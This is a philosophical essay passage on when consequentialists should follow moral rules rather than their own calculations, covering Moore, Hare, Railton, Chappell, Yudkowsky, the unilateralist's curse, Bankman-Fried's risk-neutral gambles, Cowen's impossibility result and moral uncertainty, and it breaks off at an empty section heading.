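G. E. Moore reached a stricter conclusion in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepted that no kind of act is best in every case, so breaking a useful rule must sometimes be best. But he thought nobody can ever know that they are in such a case. If keeping the rule is useful in the large majority of cases, it is probably useful in any particular case, and we know too little about the effects of a particular act to overturn that presumption. We are also biased, because we usually consider breaking a rule only when we strongly want something we would gain by it.

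Moore thought that even someone who could recognize a real exception would set a harmful example by acting on it. Others would notice that her act resembled ordinary wrongdoing and overlook what justified it, and she would find it easier to approve of such acts next time. He even thought it right to punish people for justified exceptions, because letting them off would encourage others to break the rule without justification.

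Moore applied this only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He thought that rules against murder and theft qualify because people who fear for their lives or property must spend time guarding them instead of doing something better. Keeping promises also qualifies, because it helps people cooperate. He argued that people who disagree about what is good in itself can still agree on these rules, since hardly anything good is possible without a civilized society.

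### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) argues that people need two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level they follow fairly simple principles, such as "do not lie", which most people learned as children. They need these principles for the same reason drivers need habits. Nobody could drive safely while working out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and brake.

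At the critical level, we ask what would be best overall for everyone our decision affects. Hare thinks this leads to the same judgements an act utilitarian would make. We need critical thinking to decide what to do when two principles conflict, and to work out which principles are worth having. But he warns against relying on it under stress, when there is little time and we may "cook" the result to suit ourselves. For example, we can easily persuade ourselves that a lie will do us a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone.

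Hare refuses to call everyday moral principles rules of thumb. An engineer who ignores a rule of thumb feels no guilt, but a well-brought-up person feels guilty about lying even when she is sure she should lie. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be sure he was doing the right thing but would feel guilty anyway, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't.

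The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains why the best principle to accept may not be the one that would do the most good if everyone applied it correctly. If people applied it correctly, a principle that allowed adultery only when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than one that forbade adultery altogether. But people who are good at making excuses would conclude too readily that a marriage was breaking up, so it might be better if they accepted the stricter principle.

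Bernard Williams objected that nobody can combine the two ways of thinking. Someone who feels that a lie would be shameful does not see that feeling as a device for producing good outcomes, and if she starts to, it may no longer stop her from lying. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training all at once. The comparison works for rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop helping, but Hare wanted moral principles to have a firmer hold.

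McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that people often have no principle for the case they face. If so, they must keep returning to the critical level, where Hare feared they would manipulate their reasoning to get the result they wanted.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

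Railton (1984) extends the idea from rules to motives and character. He distinguishes subjective consequentialism, a decision procedure that tells people always to work out which act would do the most good and then do it, from objective consequentialism, which is only a criterion of rightness. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but doesn't assume that calculating is the way to lead it. In some emergencies, anyone who stops to calculate will act too late, and some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to need calculation.

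Railton's example is Juan, who does things for his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan answers that close relationships make the world better, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He would change how he lives if he thought it morally indefensible, but he doesn't ask himself whether it is every time he does something for her.

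*Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism* (Chappell, 2017) objects that a sophisticated utilitarian would adopt any motive that did enough good, however vile. If a demon threatened to torture innocent people unless she came to want them to suffer, she would make herself want it. Chappell agrees that this would be for the best, but denies that utilitarians should consider such a desire appropriate. His own ideal utilitarian wants everyone to do well, and relies on habits and rules because they lead her to act better.

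### How these views differ from rule utilitarianism

None of these views is rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian holds that the best set of rules determines which acts are right, as Hooker does in his version of consequentialism. Moore, Hare, Railton and Chappell recommend rules or habits, but on their views an act's own effects determine whether it is right. The difference matters most in the rare case where a lie really would do more good than the truth:

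| View | Is the lie right? | Should the person tell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule utilitarianism | Not if the best rules forbid it | No |
| Moore | Yes | No, because she can't know that it is an exception |
| Hare | Yes, judged by critical thinking | Usually not, if she has to decide under stress |
| Railton | Yes | It would be best, but a person with the most beneficial character might refuse |
| Chappell | Yes, judged by its results | Not on the strength of a rough calculation |

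Chappell adds that act and rule consequentialists may have to approve of different attitudes. Suppose a society would be better off if it taught everyone to want criminals to suffer. A rule consequentialist would have to regard that desire as appropriate. An act consequentialist could encourage the desire for its good effects and still hold that suffering is always bad.

### Rare exceptions and false alarms

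Moore's argument depends on how rare exceptions are and how well people can recognize them. Suppose people feel tempted to break a useful rule on 1,000 occasions, and breaking it really would be best on ten of them. Suppose also that they calculate fairly well. In 90 per cent of the real exceptions, they correctly conclude that they should break the rule, and in only 10 per cent of the other cases do they conclude this by mistake.

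| | Calculation favours breaking the rule | Calculation favours keeping it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other cases | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 calculations in favour of breaking the rule, only nine are correct, which is 8.3 per cent. People who act on them will do more good than harm only if:

9 × average gain > 99 × average loss

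Breaking the rule is therefore justified only if the gain from a real exception is more than 11 times the loss from a mistaken one. If the fundraiser's lie would save 40 lives when she is right and lose four when she is wrong, she should tell the truth, because the lie would have to save more than 44 lives to be justified.

The same arithmetic counts against Moore's "never". He compares the probability that the rule-breaker is right with the probability that she is wrong, but ignores how much is at stake in each case. Someone hiding a refugee may think the stranger at the door is probably harmless. She should still lie to him about who is in the house, because the lie will save a life if he is a murderer and do very little harm if he isn't.

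A second opinion helps a great deal if its errors are independent. If a colleague checks the 108 cases with the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes, she will approve about eight of the nine real exceptions and ten of the 99 others. About 45 per cent of the cases that both people approve will be real exceptions. But a colleague who wants the same result for the same reasons may approve all 108.

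Chappell makes a similar argument without numbers. If most people who conclude that they should break a rule are mistaken, and the fundraiser has no reason to think she is an exception, that is evidence against her conclusion. He also thinks a sensible consequentialist will rarely break a rule for a marginal gain. In real life, nobody could reliably detect a gain as small as the one unit in Ross's broken-promise example, and looking for it would take more effort than the gain was worth.

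### Large estimates from rough calculations

A rough calculation can also exaggerate how much good an act will do. Imagine a kind of act that does no good or harm on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of such acts are worth between −10 and 10. Someone calculates that one of them is worth 100, but calculations like hers have errors with a standard deviation of 30. If both the values and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, her best estimate is a weighted average of the calculation and what she would have expected without it:

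weight on the calculation = 10² ÷ (10² + 30²) = 0.1

best estimate = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

An act worth 100 would be ten standard deviations better than average, so a calculation that gives this value is much more likely to contain a large error than to be right. Statisticians correct for this by moving the estimate towards the average, which they call shrinkage.

An expected benefit of 10 is still a benefit, so shrinkage alone does not favour keeping a rule. It does favour keeping one when breaking that kind of rule usually does harm. If such acts are worth −20 on average, her best estimate is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8, so she should expect the act to do harm even though she calculated a benefit of 100. Better evidence could reverse this. If the standard deviation of the errors were 10 instead of 30, both weights would be 0.5 and her best estimate would be 40.

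People usually compare several plans and choose whichever looks best, which introduces another error. Suppose the fundraiser considers ten campaigns that would each do 50 units of good, and estimates the value of each with a standard error of 20. By chance she will overrate some and underrate others. The largest overestimate of the ten will average about 1.5 standard errors, or 31 units, so the campaign she chooses will look as if it does about 81 units of good. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

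When the ten campaigns are equally good, she is disappointed but loses nothing by her choice. The curse does more damage when some plans are harder to assess than others. Suppose she knows that an honest campaign will do 50 units of good. A dishonest one will in fact do 40, but its effect depends so much on who finds out that her estimate has a standard error of 30. The dishonest campaign will look better 37 per cent of the time, and when it does, it will look better by about 21 units on average. Each time she chooses it, she will do 10 units less good.

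### When one person can act alone

Some harmful acts require only one person to misjudge them. Suppose any of 20 employees at a drug company could leak a confidential document. The leak would do harm, but each employee has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them leaks it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 per cent

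Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Each employee would have to make this mistake only about once in 400 times to bring the probability of a leak down to 5 per cent. Requiring agreement is easier. If nobody leaks the document until a second employee has independently reached the same conclusion, the probability of a leak falls to 26 per cent.

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander argues that without a firm rule against assassination, every leader would face constant attempts, because some gun-owner will always believe that killing whoever is in power would be for the greater good. The country would then fall apart or become a security state. A brilliant forecaster might correctly foresee that a particular killing would turn out well, but far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are. Alexander thinks the only stable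 arrangement is for all of them to hold back, including those who are right.

He finds it harder to say which other rules deserve this status. "Act as you would want everyone to act" rules out assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to disband its army. He tentatively settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others are already breaking the norm in a way that defeats anyone who keeps it. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it forbids Alexander from exaggerating the merits of an effective charity on his blog, even though other bloggers mislead their readers. It also forbids the fundraiser from exaggerating.

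### Yudkowsky on ends and means

Random errors alone are enough to produce all the results so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that people also tend to err in their own favour. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power for everyone's good, but to use it for their own once they have it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". A biased judgement feels like a plain fact to the person making it.

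Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that sounds contradictory: for their tribe's sake, people must never cheat their way to power, even if the tribe would be better off. He deliberately makes no exception for plans that really would benefit the tribe, because a would-be dictator would claim that his plan was one of them. The rule is still consequentialist, since its purpose is to prevent the harm people do when they trust their own judgement that cheating would help. He would not apply it to an artificial intelligence that lacked the bias.

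In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues that estimating the bias and correcting for it may not work, because the correction may be biased too. Someone who wants to rob a bank for charity will also want to believe that she has allowed enough for her bias. He accepts that robbing a bank could turn out to be for the best, but says that nobody can identify such a case in advance, just as nobody can know which lottery ticket will win.

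Experience may not correct the mistake either. Yudkowsky warns about acts that usually go well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. If a certain kind of lie saves ten people 19 times out of 20 and kills 400 the other time, someone who has told it 19 times without disaster will have saved 190 people and will think that her record proves her right. But her next lie may kill more than twice that many.

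Yudkowsky supports his account of the bias with a story about evolution rather than measurements. The story is most plausible for seizing power, which would have helped our ancestors leave descendants, and less plausible for a lie that doesn't benefit the liar. He also doubts that any rule should hold in every possible situation.

### Bad rules and honest experiments

Common sense once accepted slavery. A farmer in Maryland in 1850 who hid a runaway slave was hiding what the law treated as someone else's property, and Moore counts respect for property among the most useful rules. If the farmer believed that people who take others' property for a good cause are nearly always mistaken, the argument from base rates seems to imply that he should have sent the runaway back.

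It is hard to choose which cases to count. Even if most thefts for a good cause do harm, most rescues from slavery did good. The farmer's act fits both descriptions, and he cannot decide between them by counting outcomes. He has to think about whether slavery is wrong, which is the kind of moral reasoning that following a rule was supposed to spare him.

Moore partly answered this, since his "never" applies only to useful rules and he allowed that when someone breaks a bad rule, the example may do good. But he also saw "a strong probability" in favour of keeping even a bad custom, and thought it very rare that a different rule would certainly be better. Following that advice would have made many people slow to oppose slavery.

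Chappell cites slavery as a disaster that deference to common sense made possible. He welcomes unusual arguments that lead people to care about more kinds of harm, but distrusts unusual arguments for violence, theft or fraud. On this view, opponents of slavery could refuse to own slaves, campaign against slavery and help to buy people's freedom without breaking any rule that protects anyone. But the farmer may have to break a moral rule by lying to a slave-catcher.

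The error models can also count against unusual acts that break no rule. If a doctor estimates that a new way of preventing malaria is worth 100, she should expect it to be worth only 10, based on the first set of figures above. The method may still be worth 100, and people who always dismissed such estimates would never find out. But the doctor can run a small trial and stop if it fails. The fundraiser can't test her lie on a few donors and then take it back, so she has more reason to be cautious.

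People can also dismiss an argument as "naive consequentialism" to avoid thinking about it. Yudkowsky himself imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate how much they harm others by benefiting themselves. They would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen, and need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means.

People can also be biased against breaking a rule. Suppose a scientist could save lives by leaving the uncertainties out of a flood warning, but she prides herself on never misleading anyone. She gains nothing from the simpler warning, and she may think less of herself and be judged harshly by others, which gives her selfish reasons to keep the rule. She should consider which way she is biased, instead of assuming that every argument for an exception is an excuse. Her calculation may still be wrong, because even unbiased people make random errors,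 but she has less reason to think it errs in favour of breaking the rule.

### Moller's question about sacrificing other people

Critics often ask why utilitarians don't sacrifice more of their own comfort, but in *Governing Least* the philosopher Dan Moller asks why they don't urge people to sacrifice others. Econlib reproduces his two main examples. In one, Grandma keeps tens of thousands of dollars under her mattress. A small push would probably kill her, nobody would know, and the money could save many lives instead of going to heirs who will waste it on cars and holidays. In the other, a parent who helps a well-paid son with his accounts could secretly divert $1,000 to charity.

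Many utilitarians write books telling people to give more, but few tell them to steal from their children. Moller doesn't think weakness of will explains this, because people can still admire an ideal they fail to live up to, and hardly anyone sees killing their grandmother as an ideal.

He sets aside theories that agree with ordinary morality in practice, so prudent utilitarians are not his main target. They can reply that no real grandson has the knowledge he assumes. One commenter pointed out that the push might only injure Grandma, and that she might be planning to put the money to better use herself.

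John Halstead, another commenter, argued that nearly everyone accepts sacrificing other people to some extent. For example, we keep courts even though they inevitably punish some innocent people, because we would be worse off without courts. Someone else replied that courts do not punish innocent people deliberately, so the disagreement is again about whether harming people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

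Lance Bush, a utilitarian, wrote that he does urge people to sacrifice others, and thinks they should push the man off the footbridge. But he added that utilitarians who say such things look like psychopaths and may give other people an excuse for cruelty, so they often have good reason to keep quiet. This explains their silence but makes it less reassuring. Another commenter quoted Sidgwick's view that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. If Grandma knows that her grandson agrees with Sidgwick, his silence about her mattress shouldn't reassure her much.

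Moller can also insist that the grandson knows everything he needs to know. Chappell accepts that someone could break a promise if the voice of God assured her that it would do more good. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian must admit that killing Grandma would be best if her grandson had that assurance. Many people think killing her would still be wrong because of what it does to her, not because her grandson might have miscalculated.

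Chappell suspects that we are partly reacting to the kind of person who would do such a thing. In any realistic situation the grandson would be appallingly reckless, and Chappell doubts that we have a clear intuition about the act apart from his recklessness. This may weaken the intuition as evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the killing would be right.

Deontologists face a version of the same problem. Chappell points out that almost all of them now think we may break a rule against harming people when the stakes are high enough, so they too must decide how far to trust someone's calculation that they are.

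### Recognizable exceptions and ordinary virtues

Chappell's test for breaking a rule is whether common sense would recognize the situation as a legitimate exception. For example, nearly everyone thinks it is all right to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Chappell relies on common sense because it may contain useful information that a calculation misses, and because it predicts how other people will react, and so how much the act will damage the rule-breaker's reputation.

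The fundraiser fails this test, since hardly anyone would excuse her for lying to donors about what their money buys, and Moller's grandson fails it too. But the farmer would also have failed it among slave-owning neighbours, though he might have passed in a town of abolitionists. The test is therefore only as good as the community's common sense, which someone who grew up there may find hard to judge.

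Jeff Kaufman thinks that in daily life people should be honest, kind and patient without trying to trace every remote effect. They should save hard consequentialist thinking for the few decisions with the largest effects, such as which causes to support and what work to do. Common sense is a poor guide to those decisions because it is insensitive to scale and gives little weight to the difference between helping 100 people and helping 1,000.

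Kaufman gives the example of a vegan who has a bad meal at a vegan restaurant and wonders whether to post a good review anyway, for the sake of the animals. The false review might attract meat-eaters who then conclude that even highly rated vegan food is terrible. It would also make good vegan restaurants harder to pick out. People who noticed the review was false might stop trusting what vegans say about health. Kaufman advises writing an honest review rather than trying to add up all these effects.

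The fundraiser could follow this advice by reasoning freely about which programme to support and then telling donors the truth about it. The advice would also have allowed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, to choose his career for the money he could give away, but not to gamble with his customers' deposits.

Kaufman expects the important decisions to change some daily habits, as when someone concludes that animals matter more than most people think and stops eating them. Giving up meat breaks no moral rule, but the farmer in Maryland can protect the runaway only by lying to the slave-catcher at his door. It is unclear whether he should treat this as an everyday decision, and so be honest, or as one of the few important enough to think through.

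## When very large stakes outweigh everything else

Even a calculation without errors can recommend something that seems absurd. Suppose a woman can press a button that has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the value in the world, by creating a second Earth somewhere else, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. She knows that these odds are exact. If the world is now worth 1, the expected value of one press is:

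0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

That is 2 per cent more than the world is worth now, so if she maximizes expected value she should press. If the world survives, she faces the same choice with twice as much at stake, and by the same reasoning she should press again.

| Presses | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
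| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

Expected value keeps rising because each press doubles the prize and reduces the chance of getting it by slightly less than half. After ten presses, all of that value depends on a chance of about one in 840. There is also no best time to stop, because planning one more press always raises the expected value. But if she never stops, she is certain to destroy everything.

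### Bankman-Fried's answer

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. In the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* on Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in Bentham's tradition. He felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value.

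He said that a second Earth might not double the value if people from the first would have settled it anyway, and he asked how anyone would know that the odds were as described. He then set both reservations aside and accepted the gamble as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

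FTX collapsed that November. At Bankman-Fried's trial the following year, the prosecution called Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend and the former head of his trading firm. According to a courtroom report in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), she testified that he talked about being willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as a win would make the world twice as good. With a fair coin, that bet only breaks even on average. Michigan Public (2023) reports that she also said he would risk $10 million on a coin flip for the chance to win more than that, and that he ran his businesses the same way.

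A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and he received a 25-year sentence. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that the judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had assured customers that their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments. He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

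The fraud doesn't follow from his answer about the button, because someone who is risk-neutral about well-being should not be risk-neutral about other people's savings. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a customer loses 0.69 units of well-being when her wealth halves but gains only 0.41 when it grows by half. An even bet with half her wealth therefore lowers her expected well-being. FTX's customers also hadn't agreed to any bet. A donor can be closer to risk-neutral about their own donations, because a second $10 million will buy nearly as many mosquito nets as the first.

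We also don't know how much the theory influenced him. Ellison's testimony is evidence that he thought in these terms, but people without any moral theory commit fraud too. And a disastrous result doesn't prove that the reasoning behind a bet was bad, since a bet with good odds can still lose.

Bankman-Fried's case does support the advice to distrust one's own calculations. In the interview, he treated the question of how anyone would know the odds as a distraction from the hypothetical, but it is one of the most important questions for someone running a business with other people's money. The woman with the button does know the odds, though, so his criminal conviction doesn't settle what she should do.

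### Cowen's impossibility result

Long before that interview, Cowen (1996) argued in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* that conclusions of this kind are very hard to avoid. The title refers to a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Imagine ten billion people with wonderful lives, each containing 100 units of well-being, for a total of one trillion units. A second, larger population has lives that contain a hundredth of a unit each and are barely worth living. If there are more than 100 trillion people in the second population, their total well-being is higher, and a utilitarian must say that their world is better.

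Most people disagree, perhaps because the second world lacks other things that matter, such as culture and dignity. Cowen asks whether a theory can give those things enough weight. He argues that no consequentialist theory can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The theory can rank every possible outcome against every other.
2. Total well-being is one of the things that make an outcome better.
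3. No single value can outweigh all the others just because there is enough of it.
4. No value fades away, so a large enough addition always makes a real difference, however much there is already.

The third and fourth conditions conflict. Suppose one world is better than another in every respect except well-being, and we keep adding well-being to the worse one. Either it eventually becomes the better world, which breaks the third condition, or further additions come to make almost no difference, which breaks the fourth. We can't reply that the two worlds can no longer be compared, because the first condition rules that out.

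Suppose the better world's culture and dignity are worth 1,000 points. If each unit of well-being is worth one point, the other world overtakes it after 1,000 extra units. Making each unit count for less than the one before may only postpone this. For example, if every tenfold increase in well-being adds 100 points, the other world catches up after ten such increases. To keep it behind forever, we have to cap what well-being can contribute, say at 800 points. But once that world has 799 points, no amount of extra well-being can add more than one point.

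McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, applies this argument to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. Effective altruists think scale matters, so that helping 1,000 people is much better than helping ten. Most of them also want to leave room for friendship, rights and their own projects. McLaughlin argues that no theory that compares all options can do both, because either extra well-being stops mattering at some point or it eventually outweighs everything else, which is called swamping.

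We can produce many other puzzles by starting with an easy choice and repeatedly adding something tiny to the worse option. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep raising the offer. Unless the probability that the stranger will deliver falls as fast as the offer grows, handing over the wallet will eventually have the higher expected value.

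### The train to crazy town

In a 2021 podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared following such arguments to riding a "train to crazy town". Some passengers get off early because they want to help people alive today and don't want to reach the conclusion that preventing human extinction is all that matters because the future could contain so many lives. Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, stay on, but the arguments may lead to even stranger conclusions.

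McLaughlin doubts that anyone can get off the train in a principled way before the end of the line, because the later stops don't seem to need any new premises. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but refuses to press the button has already agreed to weigh everyone's interests against each other and add them up.

This seems too strong. As one commenter pointed out, the button is a problem for expected value, and a utilitarian can reject expected value while keeping the rest of the theory. The Repugnant Conclusion involves no risk, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to pressing the button. McLaughlin replied that Cowen's argument also applies when every outcome is certain. That is true, so rejecting expected value lets people avoid the conclusion about the button but doesn't solve the general problem.

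An absolute moral rule has a similar limitation. A rule against killing the innocent would stop the doctor in Transplant however many patients the organs could save. But McLaughlin can't find a plausible rule that would also forbid pressing the button. "Never take any risk with human life" would forbid it, but would also forbid driving to work.

Another commenter thought there were three options: to stop using principles, to follow them all the way to crazy town, or to use them until their implications become too crazy. McLaughlin favours something like the third, but thinks no further principle can determine when to drop them, since that principle would have the same problem. He borrows Bernard Williams's point that it can be principled to draw a line somewhere even if there is no principled reason to draw it in any particular place. Similarly, a town needs a speed limit even though nothing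 special happens at 30 miles an hour.

### Accepting the conclusion

The simplest response is to accept whatever the argument implies. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng denies that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. He thinks that only well-being matters in itself, so on his view there are no other values for it to outweigh.

Someone who takes this position and also maximizes expected value has to press the button. She may also have to give the mugger her wallet if she can't be sure that the probability of his keeping a promise falls as fast as the size of the promise grows. She also has no guidance on when to stop pressing, because every plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one press later.

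Even Bankman-Fried found this position hard to think about when the stakes were infinite. Any chance of infinite happiness has infinite expected value, so a 1 per cent chance has the same expected value as a 50 per cent chance, though the second is obviously better. He said that nobody he knew of had thought about this and felt good about where they ended up.

### Putting a ceiling on value

A consequentialist can instead say that value has an upper limit. Let W be the world's total well-being as a multiple of what it is today, and suppose that:

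value = 1,000 × W ÷ (W + 1,000)

When W is small, this is almost equal to W, but it never reaches 1,000 however large W becomes. The ceiling makes it irrational to press forever, but the point at which the woman should stop comes surprisingly late. She should press five times, because that raises expected value from 0.999 to 1.070, and then stop, because planning a sixth press would lower it to 1.058. After five presses, there is only a 3.5 per cent chance that anything is left.

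With a formula of this shape, she will refuse the first press only if the ceiling is less than 50 times the value of today's world. But the lower the ceiling, the sooner extra lives stop mattering much. A million happy lives would add less value if a distant galaxy were already full of happy people, or if more happy people had lived in ancient Egypt. Neither fact seems relevant to how important it is to save a million people here. If there were a similar limit on how bad things can get, torturing one more person would make a terrible enough world almost no worse.

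### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another proposal is to treat very unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. A person who ignores chances below one in a million can keep her wallet. The rule helps less with the button, since each press has a 51 per cent chance of success. If she judges whole plans instead of single presses, she may still plan 20 presses, because the chance of surviving them all is about 1.4 in a million, but she may not plan 21, because that chance falls below one in a million.

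The rule also depends on how we divide the risks. Suppose a company sells 100 million heaters, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. If the company ignores the risk from each heater, it will ignore about ten deaths.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a more general difficulty in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. He can exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. He can then exchange again for a ticket with ten times as many years and 99.9 per cent of the previous chance, and so on. Each trade looks at least as good as the one before, but after 50,000 of them his chance of getting any extra life is less than one in a billion trillion.

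He has three choices. He can make all the trades, which seems reckless. He can refuse one of them, but then he turns down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, and would do so however large the gain. Or he can say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, which means rejecting transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements always ends with something better than it started with. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has at least one of these three drawbacks. Ignoring tiny probabilities has the second drawback.

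Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism may be the least bad option. This is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so good that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain benefit. He accepts that this sounds wrong, but thinks that people who deny it have to accept something worse. For instance, their choices may have to depend on what is happening in remote parts of the universe that they can't affect. A critic may still find this easier to accept than giving up the certainty of saving 100 lives for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing.

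### Refusing to compare everything

McLaughlin would give up the first of Cowen's conditions. He is more than 60 per cent confident that some values can't be compared systematically. On this view, as we add well-being to the worse world, we eventually reach a point where neither world is better, but they aren't equally good. Extra well-being can then always matter without ever outweighing everything else.

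This would not affect most ordinary uses of consequentialist reasoning. In a more recent interview, Cowen suggested that utilitarianism works for middle-sized questions, such as whether rent control does any good, but not for deciding how to live one's own life or what to do about infinite worlds. McLaughlin would not set the limits by size, because he thinks effective altruists are right to care about scale. He says they need a better account of when maximizing makes sense, and that it clearly makes sense when choosing charities, where researchers have measured large differences in cost-effectiveness.

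In 1996, though, Cowen called this way out "a surrender, not a solution". The Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant because we think the world with fewer, happier people is better. If the two worlds were incomparable, we would have no reason to object to it. Similarly, most people think it is clearly wrong to press the button and risk a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, so they do compare that gamble with the world as it is. The woman also has to choose, and hearing that the options are incomparable won't help her.

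### Karnofsky's two ways of thinking

In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested a way to limit such arguments in practice. He distinguished sequence thinking from cluster thinking. Someone using sequence thinking breaks a decision into a series of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Someone using cluster thinking considers the decision from several separate points of view and limits the weight of each, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones.

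Suppose a foundation is considering a project that might prevent a catastrophe. A five-step model gives the project 1,000 times the expected value of buying mosquito nets. If each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole model has only a 33 per cent chance. This hardly matters to a sequence thinker, because a third of 1,000 is still over 300. A cluster thinker also asks whether experts support the project, whether similar projects have worked and whether it would break any ordinary moral rule. If all three answers count against the project, a larger estimate from the model isn't enough to outweigh them.

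Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking is better for deciding what to do. One reason he favors cluster thinking for decisions is that following common-sense morality often seems to have unexpectedly good results, and violating it unexpectedly bad ones. DiGiovanni's doubts about relying on heuristics over the very long run also apply to this track record.

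Cluster thinking is also harder to check. People have to decide which points of view to include and how much weight to give each one, and several may reflect the same prejudice. Slave-owners could have rejected a sound argument for abolition because custom, religion and economic interest all counted against it. The method that protects people from bad arguments involving enormous numbers also reduces the influence of good ones.

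### Two ways to act on moral uncertainty

Swamping can also happen between moral theories. Suppose a donor has a credence of 5 per cent in a view on which her money could do 1,000 units of good by protecting future generations. She has a credence of 95 per cent in a view on which only people alive now matter, and on that view her money could do 10 units of good. One way to decide is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying what each view says is at stake by her credence in it:

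future generations: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

people alive now: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

She should then spend everything on future generations, although she thinks the view that favours this is almost certainly false. Even a 1 per cent credence in that view would be enough. If the stakes were a million units instead of 1,000, a credence of about one in 100,000 would be enough.

Under the alternative, worldview diversification, she divides her budget roughly in proportion to her credences. If she has $100,000 to give, $5,000 goes to future generations and $95,000 to people alive now, however large the stakes become.

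This looks expensive if her figures are right. Assuming that good rises in proportion to spending, the divided budget has an expected value of 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9.5, or 11.5, instead of 50. But her 5 per cent may be a poor guess. If the evidence really supports only 0.5 per cent, the comparison comes out the other way:

| Credence the evidence supports | Everything to future generations | 5% to future generations, 95% to people now |
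|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 11.5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.7 |

Diversifying makes the result depend much less on a number she can hardly estimate, but it does not make the result better on average. If she thought the two figures equally likely to be right, spending everything on future generations would have an expected value of 27.5, compared with 10.6 for the divided budget. She can reasonably prefer to diversify only if she also distrusts the 1,000 or distrusts this way of deciding.

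McLaughlin argues that accounting for moral uncertainty does not avoid Cowen's result, because when a method compares all the theories on one scale, a theory with very large stakes can still outweigh the others. Several commenters thought he was unfair to the other methods. One of these, variance voting, rescales the theories so that their verdicts vary by the same amount. In the donor's case, the 1,000 and the 10 would then count equally, and she would follow the theory in which she has 95 per cent credence. But how much a theory's verdicts vary depends on which options are available, so adding an option she would never choose can change which of the others comes out best.

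McLaughlin replied that methods like these avoid fanaticism only by refusing to make some comparisons, and that people who refuse to compare theories have little reason to insist on comparing all values within a single theory. One commenter disagreed because the reasons for doubting the two kinds of comparison may be quite different.

### The easy dupe and the dogmatist

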